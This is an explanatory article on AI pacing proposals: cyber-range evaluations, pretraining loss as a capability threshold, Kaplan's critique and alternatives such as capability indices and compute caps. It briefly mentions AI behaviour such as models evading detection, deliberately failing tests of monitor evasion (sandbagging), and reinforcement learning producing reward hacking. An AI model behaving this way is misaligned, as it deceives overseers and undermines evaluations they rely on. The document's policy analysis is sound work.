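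growth in task length = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

Suppose an exercise takes five months to build and should stay useful for another year. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the exercise's tasks would have to be about 12 times as long as those that models can handle when the work begins. If it doubles every 8 months, about four times as long would be enough. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, but building a slightly harder network each time probably will not keep up with the models.

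Tests on real software may take longer to saturate because the targets change. When a model finds a flaw, the maintainers can fix it, and the next model has to find another. That makes results harder to compare, since models released six months apart are tested on different software. These tests also need scarce experts, and developers cannot publish the details until the maintainers have fixed the flaws.

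### What undefended targets leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no one monitored the network or responded to the attack. The results therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access once defenders reacted, or cause lasting damage. In a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra, a security team would have had 15 hours to notice something wrong.

Irregular's results suggest this gap could matter. On its shorter challenges, Astra succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. In the "Evasion" category, which presumably measures how well a model avoids detection, it averaged 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Models may therefore have improved much less at the skills that tests on undefended networks do not measure.

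An undefended network is still useful for clearing weaker models, since a model that fails there is unlikely to succeed against a security team. But the test may miss some routes that attackers use. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so a model cannot get in by deceiving an employee. A real network could be harder to navigate but have more ways in.

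Evaluators will have to add defenders to learn more about the strongest models, and the results will then depend on the defenders' skill. Human teams are expensive and differ in skill. AI defenders would be cheaper and would improve along with the attackers, which could keep the test from saturating. But evaluators would also need to keep an unchanged version of the defenders to tell whether a lower success rate meant a weaker attacker or a stronger defence.

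## Pretraining loss as a proposed threshold

The AI Security Institute took five months to build a network that GPT-6.2 Astra then took over in a median of 15 hours. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Nobody has to rebuild that measure for each generation of models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that a limit on loss alone would have stopped one OpenAI model while letting a stronger one through.

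### How the measure works

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. To measure its loss, the developer gives it text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, the loss, is 1.07, and the perplexity is 2.9. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.9 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the third token 20%, the loss falls to 0.84 and the perplexity to 2.3.

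An exam marks each answer right or wrong, so a model that gets everything right cannot score any higher. Pretraining loss depends on how much probability the model gives the correct token, so it can keep falling even when the model's top guess is already right. Raising that probability from 90% to 95% roughly halves the token's contribution to the loss.

Loss has a lowest possible value because some text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a file. Nobody knows what that value is. If it is 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes only about a sixth. Two equal falls in loss may therefore be very different improvements.

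### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. He regards most modern AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures helps its competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

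OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, which reduces the risk of contamination. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, lists the abilities Pachocki associates with each value. The third column below converts the loss into the probability a model typically gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

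| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

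Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. Developers would then move on to the next limit. They would also agree on common ways to test models and check each other's safety claims.

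Pachocki's urgency comes from recent results in mathematics. After OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Loss has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in European and American law. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the model's loss stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits.

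### How closely ability follows loss

Some research supports a link between loss and ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models of different sizes did equally well on various tasks when their losses were equal, and that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain value. But the researchers kept the training text, the architecture and the method of splitting text into tokens fixed, and all three differ between rival laboratories.

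Lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity can be the less accurate one. In an extreme invented example, one model gives the correct token a 60% probability in nine cases out of ten and 1% in the tenth. A second model always gives the correct token 45% and a wrong one 50%. The first model has the higher loss (0.92 versus 0.80), but its top choice is right nine times out of ten, while the second model's is always wrong.

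Researchers may also be able to skip loss and predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula for doing this fitted several popular tests. However, the method needs benchmarks with room left for improvement, so it has the weakness that Pachocki wants to avoid.

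### What OpenAI has not decided

Pachocki did not give a value for the first limit or say when it would take effect. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to require proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each new threshold.

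The Rupture Brief noted that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. It is therefore unclear who would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. A loss of 0.76 also does not show how a model compares with people, so a limit "relative to people" would need an additional measure.

Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*. That seems too harsh, because a limit that moves only after developers meet a demanding condition could still constrain them for a long time. The criticism would be accurate if each company could judge for itself when it had met the condition.

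Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing OpenAI's top models in September had come "at a real competitive cost", which helps explain why they want limits that bind their rivals too. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki went further than his essay and said, "We must establish a stopping point."

### Why a cap would stop the weaker model first

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, a limitation Pachocki had already acknowledged.

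A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, shows Kaplan's comparison of the losses OpenAI had published with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index. The public index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* offers an outside check.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118 to 131) |
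| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140 to 144) |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144 to 149) |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131 to 139) |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed o3, at 0.902, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Changing the limit does not solve this, because any limit that blocked o3 would also have blocked GPT-4.5.

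The ranking does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests, because Epoch AI's intervals for the two models do not overlap. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses.

Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while Epoch AI's index rose by about 7 points. From GPT-4 to o3, the index rose by about 21 points, even though loss fell by less than 0.01. The early index scores are imprecise, but the difference is large. Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, which shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

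*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. A low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a developer could not use a high loss to rule out a dangerous capability.

His examples are evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements." Both agree that loss is not enough on its own. How much weight it should have is unresolved.

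### How the capability index works

Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of those who take them on the same scale. In a simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model 4 units above that difficulty succeeds 98.2% of the time, and one 5 units above it succeeds 99.3% of the time. The test can hardly distinguish those two models, so the index has to use harder tests to separate them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains that the index can also place a model that has taken only some of the tests.

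This lets evaluators replace saturated benchmarks without starting a new scale, but they still need a supply of harder ones. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a companion page titled *Epoch AI*. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce its scores. The page also warns against comparing these scores directly with Epoch AI's, because few tests connect the two scales. The close match in the table may therefore be partly luck.

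### Why two laboratories' values are not comparable

Each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. A company with many repetitive files could report a lower loss than a rival with an equally good model. According to Kaplan, only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, not the heights.

Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 90. If one splits the file into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer tokens, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.125. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, another set of notes, also explains that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary.

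This can even distort comparisons within a company. OpenAI switched to a new set of tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz was concerned that its graph might not correct for the change. If the same code took 5% fewer tokens under the new set, o3's loss of 0.902 would be about 0.857 per old token, and some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would disappear. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had admitted to using only a small amount of held-out data.

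Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of the problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also thought a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all developers. The dataset would have to stay secret so that laboratories couldn't train on it.

### Gaming the number and shifting the risk

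The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can easily make loss look worse, for example by changing the training data mix or the evaluation format. Developers normally want the lowest possible loss, but under a cap they would benefit from reporting a higher one.

Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever producing the letter Z, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. More subtly, if a model with a loss of 0.70 gave one correct token in every hundred a probability of only one in a million, its measured loss would rise to about 0.83, worse than that of OpenAI's recent models.

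Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to recover hidden abilities. But Larsen and colleagues think it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokens or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring outputs, so a model can learn to score well without doing what people wanted. A developer might end up with a smaller pretrained model and much more reinforcement learning.

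In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. If it spent that time on more reinforcement learning for existing models, the delay would have had some of the effect Kaplan fears from a cap.

Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep finding better training methods while a cap was in force. If methods became three times as efficient during a year-long cap, a developer could use the whole gain in its first training run afterwards. Someone could also steal the unused methods. A cap may also come too late to prevent a superhuman AI researcher, because existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into it.

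They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply. They think that what loss doesn't measure makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and that improving a first shared standard would be easier than creating one later. This is a fair answer to Kaplan's first two objections but a weaker one to the third, because a cap that made training more dangerous could do harm before anyone improved it.

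### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants limits to draw on three other measures:

- a general capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

He also proposes that outside evaluators, some embedded in the labs, check the figures for models the public cannot use. Regulatory scrutiny might also deter companies from gaming the measures. Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete metric. The post largely addresses that complaint.

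Together these measures cover what loss leaves out, but each is hard to rely on. The general score depends on unsaturated benchmarks. A model could deliberately fail a test of its ability to evade monitors, and OpenAI has admitted that it probably cannot reliably detect such deliberate failure. Anthropic has also struggled to define its own threshold for the pace of research. Access for outside evaluators is therefore the most valuable part of Kaplan's proposal, and it would improve Pachocki's just as much.

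Lorica (2026) takes a similar view in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. He acknowledges that pretraining loss has outlasted many benchmarks, but thinks the share of AI development done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention.

Another option is to limit the resources companies use rather than what their models can do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Companies would then move computing from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway AI progress, by about a year. The plan doesn't rely on capability tests, so neither saturation nor sandbagging would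 affect it. But a company could quickly switch the computing back when the cap ended.

### What a general measure leaves out

Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not show what a model can do. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Developers would therefore have to set a limit without knowing which dangers lay just beyond it.

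OpenAI's figures are also for code. Removing virology papers from a model's training data, or adding thousands more, might greatly change its ability to help with a biological weapon while hardly changing its loss on internal code. A general capability index has a milder form of this problem, because a high score in mathematics can offset a low one in biology.

This also limits which safeguards a loss threshold can require. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, it knew to add filters for biology. If a model crossed a loss limit, its developer would need other tests to decide which uses to block, though it could still stop training, improve its monitoring or protect the weights better.

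On the other hand, a capability threshold covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and suspects there may be no tests for them today. Developers can forecast loss before a training run ends, so a limit at 0.70 would give them a fixed point at which to stop and look for new dangers before continuing.
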